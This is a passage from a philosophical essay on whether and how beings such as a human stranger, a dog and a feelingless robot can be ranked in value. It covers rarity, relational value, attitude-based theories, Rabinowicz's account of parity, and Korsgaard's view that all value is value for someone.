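Rarity may work partly like a condition. Bradford imagines a factory fault that produces a single toothbrush curled like a corkscrew. The toothbrush is unique, but nobody would think it valuable for its own sake. Kagan and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley therefore suggest that rarity can increase the value a thing already has but cannot create value. If so, no amount of rarity could rank a worthless toothbrush above a good violin.

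### What kind of order relations produce

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen were not trying to build a ranking, so the consequences for ranking are inferences from their view. The simplest case is a relation that comes in degrees. They remark that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth considerably less if many survive. Let *b* be an object's value apart from rarity, let *n* be the number of such objects that survive, and let *m*(*n*) be a multiplier that falls as *n* rises. The object's value is then

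*V* = *b* × *m*(*n*).

A common object with *b* = 6 and a multiplier of 1 has a value of 6. A rare one with *b* = 2 and a multiplier of 5 has a value of 10, so it ranks higher even though its value apart from rarity is lower. If *b* is zero, rarity adds nothing. Since each object gets a single number, the order is transitive and complete.

Other relations rank things more coarsely. A dress either belonged to Diana or did not, so that relation alone produces only two levels. Rarity also cannot rank objects of the same kind against one another. Bradford puts the number of surviving Stradivarius violins at about 650, and each is as rare a Stradivarius as any other. We also have to choose how to describe an object's kind before we can say how rare it is, because the same instrument is one of about 650 Stradivarius violins and one of a far larger number of violins.

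An object's rank can also change while the object stays the same. Beardsley pointed out that the post office could take away a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more. He concluded that the stamp was not valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that he assumed that only a thing's own properties can make it valuable for its own sake, which they dispute.

Bradford argues that cases like this have a more troubling implication. If uniqueness increases value, and we have some reason to increase value, then we have some reason to destroy every Stradivarius but one. The loss of the others would count heavily against doing so, but Bradford thinks there is no reason in favour of it at all. If uniqueness added very little value, we might simply fail to notice the reason, but such a small increase would not explain why the last Stradivarius would deserve far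 more protection than any single one does now.

Bradford's solution is to replace uniqueness with irreplaceable value. An object has irreplaceable value when its good-making properties include one that nothing new can acquire, such as having been made by Stradivari. We have reason to preserve such objects, but no reason to destroy others to make one unique. Objects can then be ranked both by how valuable they are and by how irreplaceable they are. Paintings by Claude Monet and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter, are all irreplaceable, but Bradford assumes that a Monet is worth more. If two objects have the same amount of value, the one with fewer surviving counterparts is more irreplaceable. A museum might therefore have a stronger reason to protect the last surviving work of a minor painter than one of many works by a better one.

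Such rankings can differ from Moore's even for an original painting and a copy that matches it down to the last atom. By Moore's definition, the two must have exactly the same intrinsic value. But if having been painted by the artist is a good-making property, the original ranks above the copy, and nobody could discover this by examining the two canvases alone. If a thief secretly swapped them, the stolen painting would still rank above the one in the museum. A Moorean can explain our preference for the original by appealing to sentiment, or by ranking the states of affairs that include each painting's history.

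When several relations matter, each can produce a different ranking. Suppose that we score a gun from Verdun at 8 for historical importance and 2 for rarity, and an obscure prototype pistol at 3 and 9. With equal weights, the pistol comes first by 12 to 10. If historical importance counts double, the gun comes first by 18 to 15. Without weights, we can rank one object above another only when it does at least as well on every relation and better on at least one. That gives a partial order, in which neither the gun nor the pistol ranks above the other. Individualists have the same difficulty when they compare a dog's emotions with an octopus's skill at solving problems.

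### The dog and the robot

If a dress can be valuable for its own sake, so can a robot that feels nothing. Someone who accepts extrinsic final value could say that the child's robot is valuable partly because the child grew up with it. A new robot of the same model, loaded with the same memories, might be exactly like the old one but would rank lower because it lacked that history. A backup could restore everything the robot had stored, but not the machine the child grew up with, so part of the robot's value would be, in Bradford's terms, irreplaceable.

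The child's love does not prove that the robot has such value. Langton mentions a tattered teddy bear that a child values for its own sake, although it has no value. She contrasts it with a yapping chihuahua that may have intrinsic value, although a friend of the owner values it only for the owner's sake. Tucker would probably say that the robot has sentimental value for the child, which gives other people a reason to care about the child's loss but does not raise the robot in an impartial ranking.

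Even if the relationship makes the robot valuable for its own sake, the robot may not rank above the dog. The dog has a relationship with the rescuer as well as a capacity for pain, so the robot would come first only if the child's attachment outweighed both. The theory of extrinsic final value does not show that it would. The same theory could rank the rescuer's dog above an identical stray, which an individualist would not do. If being loved raised everyone's rank, the theory could also rank a stranger with no friends below one with many, but a supporter can deny that being loved is one of the relations that matter.

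Final value also differs from moral status. A curator who lets Diana's dress burn may lose something valuable for its own sake, but she does not wrong the dress. Delon argues for the further claim that relations can also ground moral status. If only the claim about final value is true, the child's love could make the robot more worth saving without giving the rescuer any duty to the robot.

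## The view that rankings come from attitudes

Someone who treasures Diana's dress can explain its value by its history, but that leaves open why the history matters. One answer is that people care about it. Some philosophers extend this answer to every kind of value. On their view, every ranking holds because of attitudes, even one based on beings' intrinsic capacities. They disagree about whether the relevant attitudes are those people actually have, those people would have if they were better informed, or those that are fitting.

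### Actual attitudes

According to simple subjectivism, people's actual attitudes set the ranking, and "A ranks above B" means that someone prefers A to B. If the rescuer prefers the dog to the stranger, the dog ranks higher for the rescuer, and no fact about the stranger could show this to be a mistake. A friend who prefers the stranger isn't mistaken either. Because each ranking follows a person's preferences, someone with circular preferences has a circular ranking.

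We have to decide whose attitudes count before we can combine individual rankings into one for a whole society. In *Nonhuman Value*, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) call theories that base value on attitudes "subject-based", because they start from the views of moral subjects, meaning beings that can hold moral views. Something that is not a subject can still gain some standing if a subject values it for its own sake, however odd the reason. If one person values ecosystems in this way and another values handkerchiefs, both qualify.

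Some animals and some future AI systems might qualify as subjects. Owe and colleagues point out that people could make enough copies of digital subjects to outvote humans. A manufacturer could then raise the rank of robots by producing more robots that prefer robots.

Simple subjectivism also has trouble with people whom nobody values. Langton discusses Maria von Herbert, a young woman who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a second letter, she described a vast emptiness inside and around her and said she felt almost superfluous. Langton uses her case against Korsgaard's later view that human beings have value because they confer it on themselves. On that view, Maria had no value because she did not value herself, and her despairing opinion of herself was correct. Langton reads Korsgaard as accepting this consequence.

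A subjectivist could answer that other people's attitudes also give things value, so Maria had whatever worth her friends gave her. But the same problem arises for someone who is both despairing and friendless. Most people think such a person has the same rank as everyone else.

### Better-informed attitudes

Actual attitudes often rest on mistakes. A rescuer might rank the dog below the robot because they falsely believe that dogs feel no pain. Some subjectivists therefore appeal to the attitudes people would have under better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of a subjectivist who thinks a person is admirable because anyone who knew all the facts and reflected on them adequately would admire that person. On this version, "A ranks above B" means that informed and reflective valuers would prefer A to B, so a whole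 society could be wrong about where dogs rank.

Subjectivists have to describe the better conditions without using evaluative terms. They can define "reflected adequately" as something like "reflected for a long time and without contradiction", but not as "reflected until they reached the right ranking", because the theory is supposed to explain what makes a ranking right.

Two people might know everything about the dog's pain and still care about it to different degrees. The subjectivist could then give each of them a separate ranking, or rank A above B only when every informed person would prefer A. The second option gives one ranking for everyone, but it leaves A and B unranked if informed people would disagree about them. Better information might have changed Maria's low opinion of herself if that opinion rested on false beliefs, but a person can know all the facts about herself and still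 find nothing worth valuing.

### Fitting attitudes

Fitting-attitude theories explain value by the attitudes that things merit. A person is admirable if she merits admiration, even if nobody admires her. On these theories, "A ranks above B" means that it is fitting to prefer A to B or, in some versions, that we ought to prefer A or have reason to. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano applied this idea to rankings. He held that one good is better than another if it is correct to prefer the first for its own sake. A. C. Ewing gave the theory its classic statement in the 1940s, and T. M. Scanlon revived interest in it in 1998.

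The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the fitting-attitude approach between subjectivism and primitivism, the view that facts about value have no further explanation. Moore was a primitivist about goodness. A fitting-attitude theorist, by contrast, explains goodness in terms of a norm as well as a human response.

Critics object that this reverses the explanation, since it is fitting to value the stranger because she is valuable. One reply is Scanlon's version, known as the buck-passing account, on which calling the stranger valuable means that she has other properties that give us reasons to respond to her in certain ways. Those reasons come from properties such as her capacity to think and feel, and her value isn't a further reason. The theory explains what it is for one being to rank above another but not which beings do, so a fitting-attitude theorist could accept Kagan's ranking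 by individual capacities or a ranking in which relationships also count.

Another difficulty is that some reasons to prefer a thing have nothing to do with its worth. Suppose a tyrant will burn down a hospital unless the rescuer comes to prefer the robot to the stranger. The rescuer then has an excellent reason to acquire that preference, if possible, but the robot has not become better than the stranger. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. The obvious response is that the threat makes the preference useful without making the robot merit it. This response requires an account of merit that does not already assume a ranking.

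### From permissible preferences to parity

We often think that more than one preference is reasonable. In *Value Relations* (2008), Rabinowicz builds a general theory of ranking on this observation. He starts from a 2002 paper in which Ruth Chang defended parity. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, who seem comparable as artists, although we may not want to rank either above the other or call them equal.

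Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally good. If they were, a slightly better version of Mozart would have to be better than Michelangelo. We can doubt that he would be, so we can doubt that the original two are equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang starts with a bad composer who is clearly worse than Michelangelo and imagines improving him a little at a time, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Mozart. If no such small improvement can make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Rabinowicz notes that this argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, since comparability might fade gradually as the improvements add up. He therefore defends only the claim that parity is possible.

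In 2004 the philosopher Joshua Gert proposed explaining parity through preferences. On his account, one item is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it. For two items to be on a par, rationality must permit either preference, and the two must compare in the same way with every third item. Rabinowicz drops the second condition as too strong, because it would make any improved version of Mozart better than Michelangelo. Gert also gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference, and one item is better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's.

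This rule gives the wrong results when two items are on a par and each has an improved version. Rabinowicz's example is a choice between a trip to Australia (*A*) and a trip to South Africa (*S*). Let *A*+ and *S*+ be the same trips with a bonus of $100. Each trip is better with the bonus, so by Gert's rule

min(*A*+) > max(*A*) and min(*S*+) > max(*S*).

If the highest point of the ordinary Australia trip, max(*A*), is at least as high as that of the ordinary South Africa trip, max(*S*), then min(*A*+) is above max(*S*), and Australia with the bonus is better than South Africa. If max(*S*) is at least as high as max(*A*), then South Africa with the bonus is better than Australia. At least one of these conditions must hold, so adding $100 must make at least one of the trips better than the other. But for a traveller who finds the two countries hard to compare, the bonus need not make either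 trip better than the other.

The rule fails because it uses a separate range for each item. A bonus might move the permissible range for a trip to Australia from 10–30 to 11–31. These ranges overlap, so under the rule the trip with the bonus is not better, even though everyone who considers both should prefer it.

### Rabinowicz's model

Rabinowicz replaces the separate ranges with whole orderings. He takes every ordering that a rational person familiar with the items could have, and uses these orderings to define the relations between items as follows.

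- A is better than B if every permissible ordering puts A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ordering puts them level.
- A and B are on a par if some permissible orderings put A above B and others put B above A.
- A and B are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves the pair unranked.

To apply this to the fire, suppose the building also contains a second robot, slightly better than the first but otherwise identical. Suppose also that only two orderings are permissible.

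| Place | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Stranger | Stranger |
| Second | Dog | Improved robot |
| Third | Improved robot | Robot |
| Fourth | Robot | Dog |

The stranger is better than the other three because she comes first in both orderings. The improved robot is better than the ordinary one because it ranks higher in both. But the dog is above both robots in the first ordering and below both in the second, so it is on a par with each of them.

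Parity therefore isn't equality. If the dog and the ordinary robot were equally good, anything better than that robot would also be better than the dog, but the improved robot is not better than the dog. Parity also isn't transitive. The ordinary robot is on a par with the dog, and the dog is on a par with the improved robot, but the two robots are not on a par.

Betterness is still transitive in Rabinowicz's model. If every permissible ordering puts A above B and B above C, and each ordering is transitive, then every one of them puts A above C. Rabinowicz admits that deriving transitivity this way is a weakness as well as a strength. Many philosophers think that "better than" is transitive simply because of what it means, but in his model its transitivity depends on the claim that rational preferences must be transitive, which is plausible but less certain.

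Parity is different from ignorance about the options. One rescuer might prefer to save the dog and another the robot because they guess differently about whether the robot can feel. Rabinowicz assumes that people are familiar with what they are comparing, so that disagreement alone would not put the dog and the robot on a par. Parity would require both preferences to remain permissible once the rescuers knew what the robot was like.

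The model also allows many relations besides these four. A person can prefer A to B, prefer B to A, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude to the pair. One or more of these attitudes might be permissible, in any combination, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two items, only a few of which have ordinary names.

Two things are incomparable only if it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz's clearest cases involve things of different kinds, such as a person and a state of affairs. He also considers a parent who must choose which of two children to save. Perhaps it would be wrong to prefer either child and also wrong to be indifferent between them. He is unsure whether these attitudes would be irrational or immoral, and the children would be incomparable in his sense only if the attitudes were irrational.

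### What parity permits

Parity gives the rescuer some choice. Rabinowicz tentatively suggests that an option is worth choosing if at least one permissible ordering ranks nothing above it. In the example, only the stranger meets this standard. If she has already escaped, the rescuer may save either the dog or the improved robot. Saving the ordinary robot would be a mistake, because both orderings rank the improved one above it. But if the improved robot is not in the building, the rescuer may save either the dog or the ordinary robot.

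This freedom can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the owner of the improved robot holds the first ordering and trades the robot for the dog. The owner's preferences then shift to the second ordering, and the owner trades the dog for the ordinary robot. Each trade follows a permissible ordering, but both orderings rank the ordinary robot below the improved one. Rabinowicz describes a similar sequence and attributes it to changing preferences or unresolved conflicts, combined with a failure to look ahead.

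Whether the model ranks humans above animals depends on which orderings are permissible. If we add a third ordering that puts the dog first, the stranger is no longer better than the dog, and the two are on a par. If we allow every possible ordering, nothing is better than anything else. If only one ordering is permissible and it has no gaps, the ranking is complete. The model doesn't determine which orderings are permissible, so people who disagree about the rank of animals will disagree about which orderings to include.

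Part of the disagreement may come from comparing beings in different respects. Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par as artists even if one was much better company. Someone who would rather live with a dog than with a stranger prefers the dog as a companion, but that preference isn't necessarily permissible when choosing whose life to save.

Critics can also question whether a preference is separate from a judgment of value. A person who prefers the dog to the robot normally seems to think the dog is better. If the preference included that belief, nobody could consistently recognise that the two were on a par and still prefer one. Rabinowicz therefore treats a preference as a disposition to make a reasoned choice. In *Value relations revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012), he acknowledges that the original approach is open to objections and proposes treating a preference as a difference in how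 strongly we favour each item.

### Respect, love, admiration and use

A preference compares things as objects of choice, but people also value things in ways that differ in kind. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that respect, love, admiration and use are different ways of valuing, not different amounts of the same thing. We might show respect for the stranger by asking for her consent, love for the dog by looking after it, and admiration for a well-designed robot by studying how it works. We also use the robot to clean the floors. Scanlon's account allows for this variety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that understanding a thing's value often includes knowing how to value it, since a piece of music and a friendship call for different responses.

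Rabinowicz's model can produce a separate ranking for each response. One being is more admirable than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering by admiration. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz develops a version of the model based on fitting emotions instead of preferences.

A being may have a clear place in one of these rankings but no clear place overall. The robot might come first for usefulness, ahead of the dog and the stranger. But if it is not a fitting object of respect, it has no place in the ranking for respect, which is different from coming last. Similarly, it makes little sense to call Mozart a worse sculptor than Michelangelo, because Mozart was not a sculptor.

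A pluralist can still rank across responses by giving some of them priority. For example, we might hold that things that merit only use should never come before someone who merits respect. This puts the stranger above a mindless robot without any common unit of value. But it doesn't help when neither response has priority, as when a dog merits love and a brilliantly designed machine merits admiration.

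Even when a rescuer must save something, the choice may not reveal an overall ranking. Rabinowicz argues that people sometimes choose because they have to, while the conflict between their reasons remains unresolved. Such a choice does not express a preference, so it does not show that the chosen being ranks higher.

A response can also be fitting for one person but not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts awe, which is fitting for anyone faced with an awesome thing, with shame, which is fitting mainly for the person who did the shameful act. The rescuer's love for the dog seems more like shame in this respect. It may be fitting for someone who has lived with the dog but not for every passer-by, so people's rankings by love could differ even when nobody has made a mistake.

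### If attitudes change

If a ranking depends on attitudes, it seems bound to change when those attitudes change. Suppose people stopped caring about dogs and became devoted to household robots that feel nothing. Simple subjectivism appears to imply that the robots would then rank above the dogs, even though neither the robots nor the dogs had changed.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe how someone who grounds value in preferences can avoid this result. People can care about dogs in a possible world where everyone is indifferent to dogs' pain, just as they can value a forest that will outlast them. If our actual attitudes confer value on the dogs in that world, those dogs still rank above the robots there, so dogs would not rank below robots if everyone stopped caring about dogs.

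This reply stops rankings from depending on imagined changes of attitude, but it is less helpful with real changes. Attitudes have varied from one century to another, and many societies have ranked some human beings far below others. If all these attitudes count, they support conflicting rankings. If only present attitudes count, people a century from now can say the same of their own attitudes, and they may care more about robots than about dogs.

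The inhabitants of the indifferent world could give the same reply. Their attitudes are the actual ones from their point of view, and by those attitudes our dogs rank below our robots. Each group can apply its ranking to every possible world, and neither can show that the other is mistaken without relying on its own attitudes. The reply therefore keeps each ranking constant across worlds but leaves it arbitrary.

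A subjectivist might say that the ranking isn't troublingly arbitrary, because we can defend it by citing the dog's capacity to suffer. But under subjectivism, suffering counts as a reason only because people care about it, so someone who doesn't care about it isn't overlooking a reason.

Universal agreement would not make a ranking objective either. Langton applies a test from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love something because it is good or whether it is good because they love it. On this test, value is objective only if it comes before the valuing. Suppose we all rank humans above dogs because humans seem more valuable to each of us. If humans are more valuable only because we all rank them higher, the ranking still fails the test. Langton accepts that some philosophers prefer a weaker standard of objectivity.

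Ranking by the attitudes people would have if they were better informed is less arbitrary. A fashion for robots that depended on false beliefs about what they feel would not affect the ranking. But if human psychology changed so much that even fully informed people were indifferent to animals, the idealised ranking would change too, unless the subjectivist again appealed to the attitudes of people as they are now.

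On a fitting-attitude theory, people who stopped caring about dogs would be failing to respond as dogs merit. The dogs would keep their rank because it never depended on what anyone felt. The theorist then has to explain what makes a preference fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the explanation appeals only to natural, non-normative facts, the theory may be a form of subjectivism, and changing attitudes could again alter the ranking. If the explanation appeals to a norm that does not depend on human psychology, changes in attitude cannot alter the ranking, but the ranking then comes from the norm rather than the attitudes.

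## The view that beings cannot be ranked because all value is value for someone

People who rank beings by their capacities, their relations or the responses they merit all assume that one being can matter more than another. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects that assumption in *Animal Selves and the Good*. She objects to the claim that humans are more important than other animals because she thinks it makes almost no sense, not because she thinks animals are just as important.

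### Important to whom?

Korsgaard starts from the premise that nothing can be important without being important *to* someone, usually a person or an animal, both of which she calls "creatures". Likewise, nothing can be good without being good *for* some creature. She describes value as tethered, because it cannot exist apart from the creature it is value for.

In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) argues that all value is value for someone. If she is right, anyone who says that humans matter more than dogs has to say to whom they matter more. Humans may matter more to other humans, but that shows only partiality. A woman can care more about her brother than about a stranger without thinking that he is worth more. We could rank humans and dogs absolutely only from a standpoint that belonged to no creature, and nothing would matter from such a standpoint. Korsgaard therefore denies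 that there is any point of view from which we can plausibly rank the subjects to whom things are important.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked Korsgaard whether it would make a difference if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard answered that this would not show that humans were more important absolutely, unless some further theory connected God with absolute value.

Moore would have rejected the argument's premise that all value is value for someone. He thought "good for her" could only mean that something is good and she has it, or that her having it is a good state of affairs. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a 2025 draft of part of a book, Korsgaard replies to the first reading that a carrot is good for a rabbit but not for a cat. If the carrot were simply good, a cat that had one would benefit too. She also rejects the second reading, because the obvious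 reason why it is good that someone has friends is that friends are good for that person.

A follower of Moore could answer that the carrot is only a means to the rabbit's health, which is good in itself. Korsgaard would presumably say that the rabbit's health is good because it is good for the rabbit. The example shows that what benefits a creature depends on its nature, but not whether the benefit is good only because it is good for the creature.

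### Why "almost", and why this is not relativism

Korsgaard denies that tethered value implies relativism, the view that some things are important to you and others to me, but nothing is important absolutely. The stranger's escape from the fire is good *for* the stranger, but everyone who can think about value may have to agree that it is worth bringing about. It would then be good from every point of view, which Korsgaard considers the same as being good absolutely.

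According to Korsgaard, we cannot simply assume that it is good when creatures get what is good for them, because value that is not for anyone in particular would be untethered. We would have to show that it is in some way good from everyone's point of view that the stranger, or creatures generally, should get what is good for them. She calls this a tall order and does not attempt it in *Animal Selves and the Good*.

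Korsgaard says "almost" because absolute value remains possible. Humans would matter more absolutely if their good mattered more even from the other animals' own points of view. Bernstein's *Fellow Creatures*, a review of Korsgaard's 2018 book of the same name, asks whether anyone could seriously hold that the human good is part of a mountain goat's good. A devoted dog might put its owner first, but that would not show that human good matters more to goats, fish and stray dogs. Korsgaard thinks humans could matter more absolutely only if human good were the purpose towards which everything strives, an idea she regards as a religious inheritance. She finds it more consistent to say, as Kant did, that what happens to animals does not matter for its own sake at all, though she thinks that position is untenable too.

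### Creatures with a good of their own

Korsgaard separates two senses of "good" to explain why there is any value. In the functional sense, a thing is good when it does its job well, and whatever helps it do so is good for it. A whetstone is good for a knife because it sharpens the knife, and sharpness makes a knife good. In the final sense, something is good when it is worth having for its own sake. Nothing is good for a knife in this sense, because a knife has no point of view.

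Following Aristotle, Korsgaard says that the function of a living thing is to keep itself alive and to reproduce. Rain is functionally good for a plant because it helps the plant do this. An animal also perceives the world and acts on what it perceives, which keeps it alive only if food attracts it and danger repels it. Korsgaard calls such experience "valenced". An animal with valenced experience pursues its functional goods as ends, and they then become final goods as well. On her account, final goods came into the world with animals. She defines "animal" by this way of functioning, so sponges fit her definition poorly even though biologists classify them as animals.

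Critics may object that if life evolved, nothing has a natural purpose. Most animals age and die, which may help their species adapt, so it is unclear why an individual's function would be to preserve itself. Korsgaard answers that functions exist from a point of view. A conscious animal identifies with its self and not with its genes, so ageing can be good for the species without being good for the animal.

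Creatures can also be wrong about their own good. Humans evolved to crave salt and fat when food was plentiful because lean times would follow. Where lean times never come, satisfying the craving does people no good. In Korsgaard's theory, unlike simple subjectivism, a thing can be good for someone who does not want it.

Korsgaard's account could also answer Langton's objection that, if people have value only because they value themselves, Maria von Herbert seems to have had none. In another review of *Fellow Creatures*, Saunders quotes Korsgaard's statement that a creature values herself by pursuing her own functional good. If so, Maria valued herself whenever she ate or sought comfort, even if she thought little of herself. This answer would be harder to apply to someone who had stopped looking after herself altogether. Saunders knows of no reply by Korsgaard to Langton.

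### Price and dignity

Korsgaard argues in *On the Value of People and Animals* that a creature can matter without being useful or dear to another, even if everything good is good for some creature. She draws on Kant's distinction between things with a price, which we can replace with something equivalent, and beings with dignity, which have no equivalent.

Korsgaard contrasts this view with utilitarianism, which holds that creatures matter because their lives contain pleasure or satisfaction. Tom Regan called creatures seen this way "receptacles". If a farmer painlessly kills a contented cow and raises an equally contented one in its place, the amount of pleasure in the world stays the same. For Kant, by contrast, a person's pleasure matters only because the person does. Korsgaard supports this by arguing that someone who gives up a small pleasure now for a greater one later gets something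 in return, but she gets nothing if we sacrifice her pleasure for someone else's greater one.

Kant ascribed dignity only to beings capable of morality. Korsgaard thinks any creature for whom things can be good or bad has dignity, which includes every sentient animal. Since dignity does not come in amounts, no creature can have more of it than another. In the 2025 draft she adds that even regarding two lives as equal in value gives them a price in Kant's sense, because we can exchange equals without loss. The stranger and the dog therefore have no places on a common scale, not even equal ones.

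Kant's contrast still ranks what has dignity above what has a price, since he describes dignity as raised above all price. Tucker's remark that the value of persons has no degrees also allows a ranking with two levels, persons above everything else. Korsgaard in effect moves all sentient animals to the upper level.

Korsgaard argues that when I choose to do something, I treat my end as worth pursuing. But my ends are good only because they are good for me, so I must be treating myself as someone whose good matters absolutely. Much of what is good for me, such as avoiding pain, is good for me as an animal. Korsgaard concludes that consistency requires me to regard other animals as ends in themselves too. Kahn doubts this in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, because people might value their own animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being.

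Korsgaard thinks nobody could honestly value only rational animals. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason permanently and then be tortured, and she expects that nobody would sincerely say the torture did not matter. Kahn answers that when students hear a similar story, in which they lose all their memories before the torture, most do not agree that they should be afraid. Fear would not prove much anyway, since many people care what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves. Classroom reactions to losing one's memory are weak evidence about losing one's reason. But Korsgaard's argument rests on consistency, and a person can consistently value only rational animals and so could still rank humans above dogs.

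### No adding across creatures

Korsgaard thinks goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, not a property of the thing. If it were a property, we could add up good things, as we can put red flowers together to make a red bouquet. On her view this kind of addition fails, because what is good for one person plus what is good for another need not be good for anyone.

In Korsgaard's example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. Bella loves chocolate more than Adam does, so if we give her some of his, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9. The total goes from 12 to 14, and most utilitarians would approve. Korsgaard says only that the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, because there is no such person as Adam-plus-Bella for whom it is better.

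If we write each outcome as a pair, with Adam's happiness first, her view allows one outcome to be better than another only when at least one number is higher and none is lower. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. So (6, 9) is better than both (6, 6) and (5, 9), but neither of the last two is better than the other. This gives a partial order, in which two outcomes cannot be ranked if one creature gains and another loses, as happens in almost every real decision.

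Korsgaard accepts this consequence. Taxing the rich to help the poor is usually better for the poor and worse for the rich, so we cannot defend the tax by saying that it produces more good overall. She can still defend it by appealing to justice. Following Rawls, she asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own goals in life and cared only about having the means to pursue them. Such principles are good for each person as a citizen, even if the resulting policy makes a particular person worse off.

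Even if we cannot add up what is good for different individuals, we can still compare their claims on our help. Korsgaard thinks we should save Adam's life before giving Bella a piece of chocolate, because Adam's claim is stronger. She thinks we should also save him before giving chocolate to thousands of people, since none of them has a claim as strong as his. Many people share this judgment, which is awkward for views that simply add up pleasure, because on those views enough chocolate would outweigh Adam's life.

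### Worlds with different inhabitants

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard wrote that if two scenarios contain entirely different creatures, neither can be better than the other. Saunders tests this by imagining a world whose only inhabitant is a blobfish. Our world is better for us and the other is better for the blobfish, but Korsgaard cannot say that ours is the better world. Saunders finds this implausible because our world has more individuals, species and diversity, and it contains human beings.

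Her 2025 draft answers this kind of case more fully. She describes one world whose population suits its resources and whose people live in peaceful democracies, and another where overcrowding has brought poverty, tyranny and pollution. If no one exists in both worlds, neither is better for any particular individual. She says we can't compare the worlds as objects of contemplation, but we can ask which we ought to create if we could. Anyone who created sentient beings would have a duty to make as good a world for them as possible. The peaceful world is therefore better for "whoever gets created", a description that doesn't refer to any particular individual.

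Some philosophers deny that we can owe a duty to people we identify only by a role of this kind. They also conclude that we cannot owe it to future people to slow climate change, because our policies will affect who is born, a conclusion Korsgaard finds perverse. Parents have duties to their children whoever those children turn out to be, and she thinks the same is true of a creator.

This is a plausible answer for her own two worlds, but it does not support Saunders's judgment. A creator who thinks only about whoever gets created will ask how well each world treats its inhabitants, and having more species does not make a world better for each of them. If the blobfish is content and many creatures in our world suffer terribly, the creator might even prefer the fish's world. Someone who shares Saunders's judgment has to hold that diversity or the existence of humans is good in a way that is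 not good for anyone, which Korsgaard denies.

### Saving the greater number

Suppose the fire has trapped three human strangers, with David in one room and Peter and Mary in another, and the rescuer can reach only one room. Most people think the rescuer should save the two. John Taurek disputed this in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count*, with a case in which he has enough of a drug to save either one person or five others. Korsgaard quotes his suggestion that he might toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. If someone urged the one person to accept death because five deaths are worse than one, that person could ask, "Worse for whom?" Korsgaard agrees with Taurek. On her view, a rescuer may owe it to each person to save that person's life if possible, but ordinarily owes it to nobody to save as many people as possible.

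Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that more people count for more because each counts for one. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that equality does not settle whether numbers count. Letting the numbers decide resembles majority rule, while Taurek's view resembles a unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto. Neither rule depends on who the voters are, so both treat them as equals.

Frances Kamm's Aggregation Argument is a stronger objection to Korsgaard's view because it appears not to add one person's good to another's. Applied to the fire, it has two premises.

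1. Saving David and saving Peter are equally good.
2. Saving Peter and Mary is better than saving Peter alone, because it is better for Mary and worse for nobody.

Saving Peter is as good as saving David, and saving both Peter and Mary is better than saving Peter alone, so saving Peter and Mary is better than saving David. Korsgaard's ban on adding value across people gives her no objection to the claim that saving both is better than saving Peter alone, because saving Mary as well is a Pareto improvement, better for Mary and worse for no one.

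Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, shows that "at least as good as" is not transitive for someone who treats David's life and Peter's as equal in value but refuses to count numbers. Saving Peter alone would be as good as saving David, and saving David would be as good as saving Peter and Mary, yet saving Peter alone would be worse than saving both Peter and Mary. Korsgaard can avoid the problem by holding that David's life and Peter's are incomparable, not equal. Saving Peter and Mary can then be better than saving Peter alone without being better than saving David. Some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, but the ranking contains no contradictions.

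Rabinowicz (2023), in *Goodness and Numbers*, also thinks that Kamm's argument fails, but his reason is that ordinary lives are seldom equally good and are typically on a par. When two options are on a par, an outcome can be better than one without being better than the other, as with the trips to Australia and South Africa.

Rabinowicz does not side with Taurek, however. He agrees with explaining "better" through fitting preferences, but thinks Taurek appeals to the wrong kind of reasons when deciding which preferences are fitting. David has an excellent reason to prefer his own survival, for instance, but this need not bear on whether his survival is the better outcome. Rabinowicz suggests that an argument similar to Kamm's, but treating lives as on a par, may succeed. In his model, it succeeds only if every permissible ordering puts saving Peter and Mary above saving David. That could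 be true even if some of these orderings put David above Peter, as long as no permissible preference for David over Peter is strong enough to outweigh the loss of Mary's whole life.

If "better" means "fitting to prefer", we can ask which outcome an impartial person should prefer without first finding someone for whom it is better. We can ask this about the stranger and the dog too, so the approach challenges more than Korsgaard's treatment of numbers. Korsgaard would need to show that such a preference is fitting only if it tracks what is good for some creature, and a fitting-attitude theorist need not grant that.

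### Whether degrees of selfhood bring the ranking back

Most people would save a stranger before a dog, and they often take this as proof that humans are more important. Korsgaard explains the choice by suggesting that death may be worse for the stranger. A creature loses its self when it dies, and she thinks creatures have selves to different degrees.

A creature has a self to the extent that its point of view is unified, both at one time and over time. This happens when earlier experience shapes later experience. Beating a dog often makes it fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating, and an animal that builds a nest has a place to return to. Animals can also make friends and acquire tastes. The more an animal's experiences build on one another, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life, not just a series of good or bad moments. An animal whose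 experiences are largely disconnected has less of a self to lose.

Korsgaard is less sure that the same is true of pain. Animals may suffer less because they do not dwell on their suffering, or more because they do not know that it will soon end. She also denies that her argument justifies any general preference for human interests, let alone the suffering that people now inflict on animals for their own benefit.
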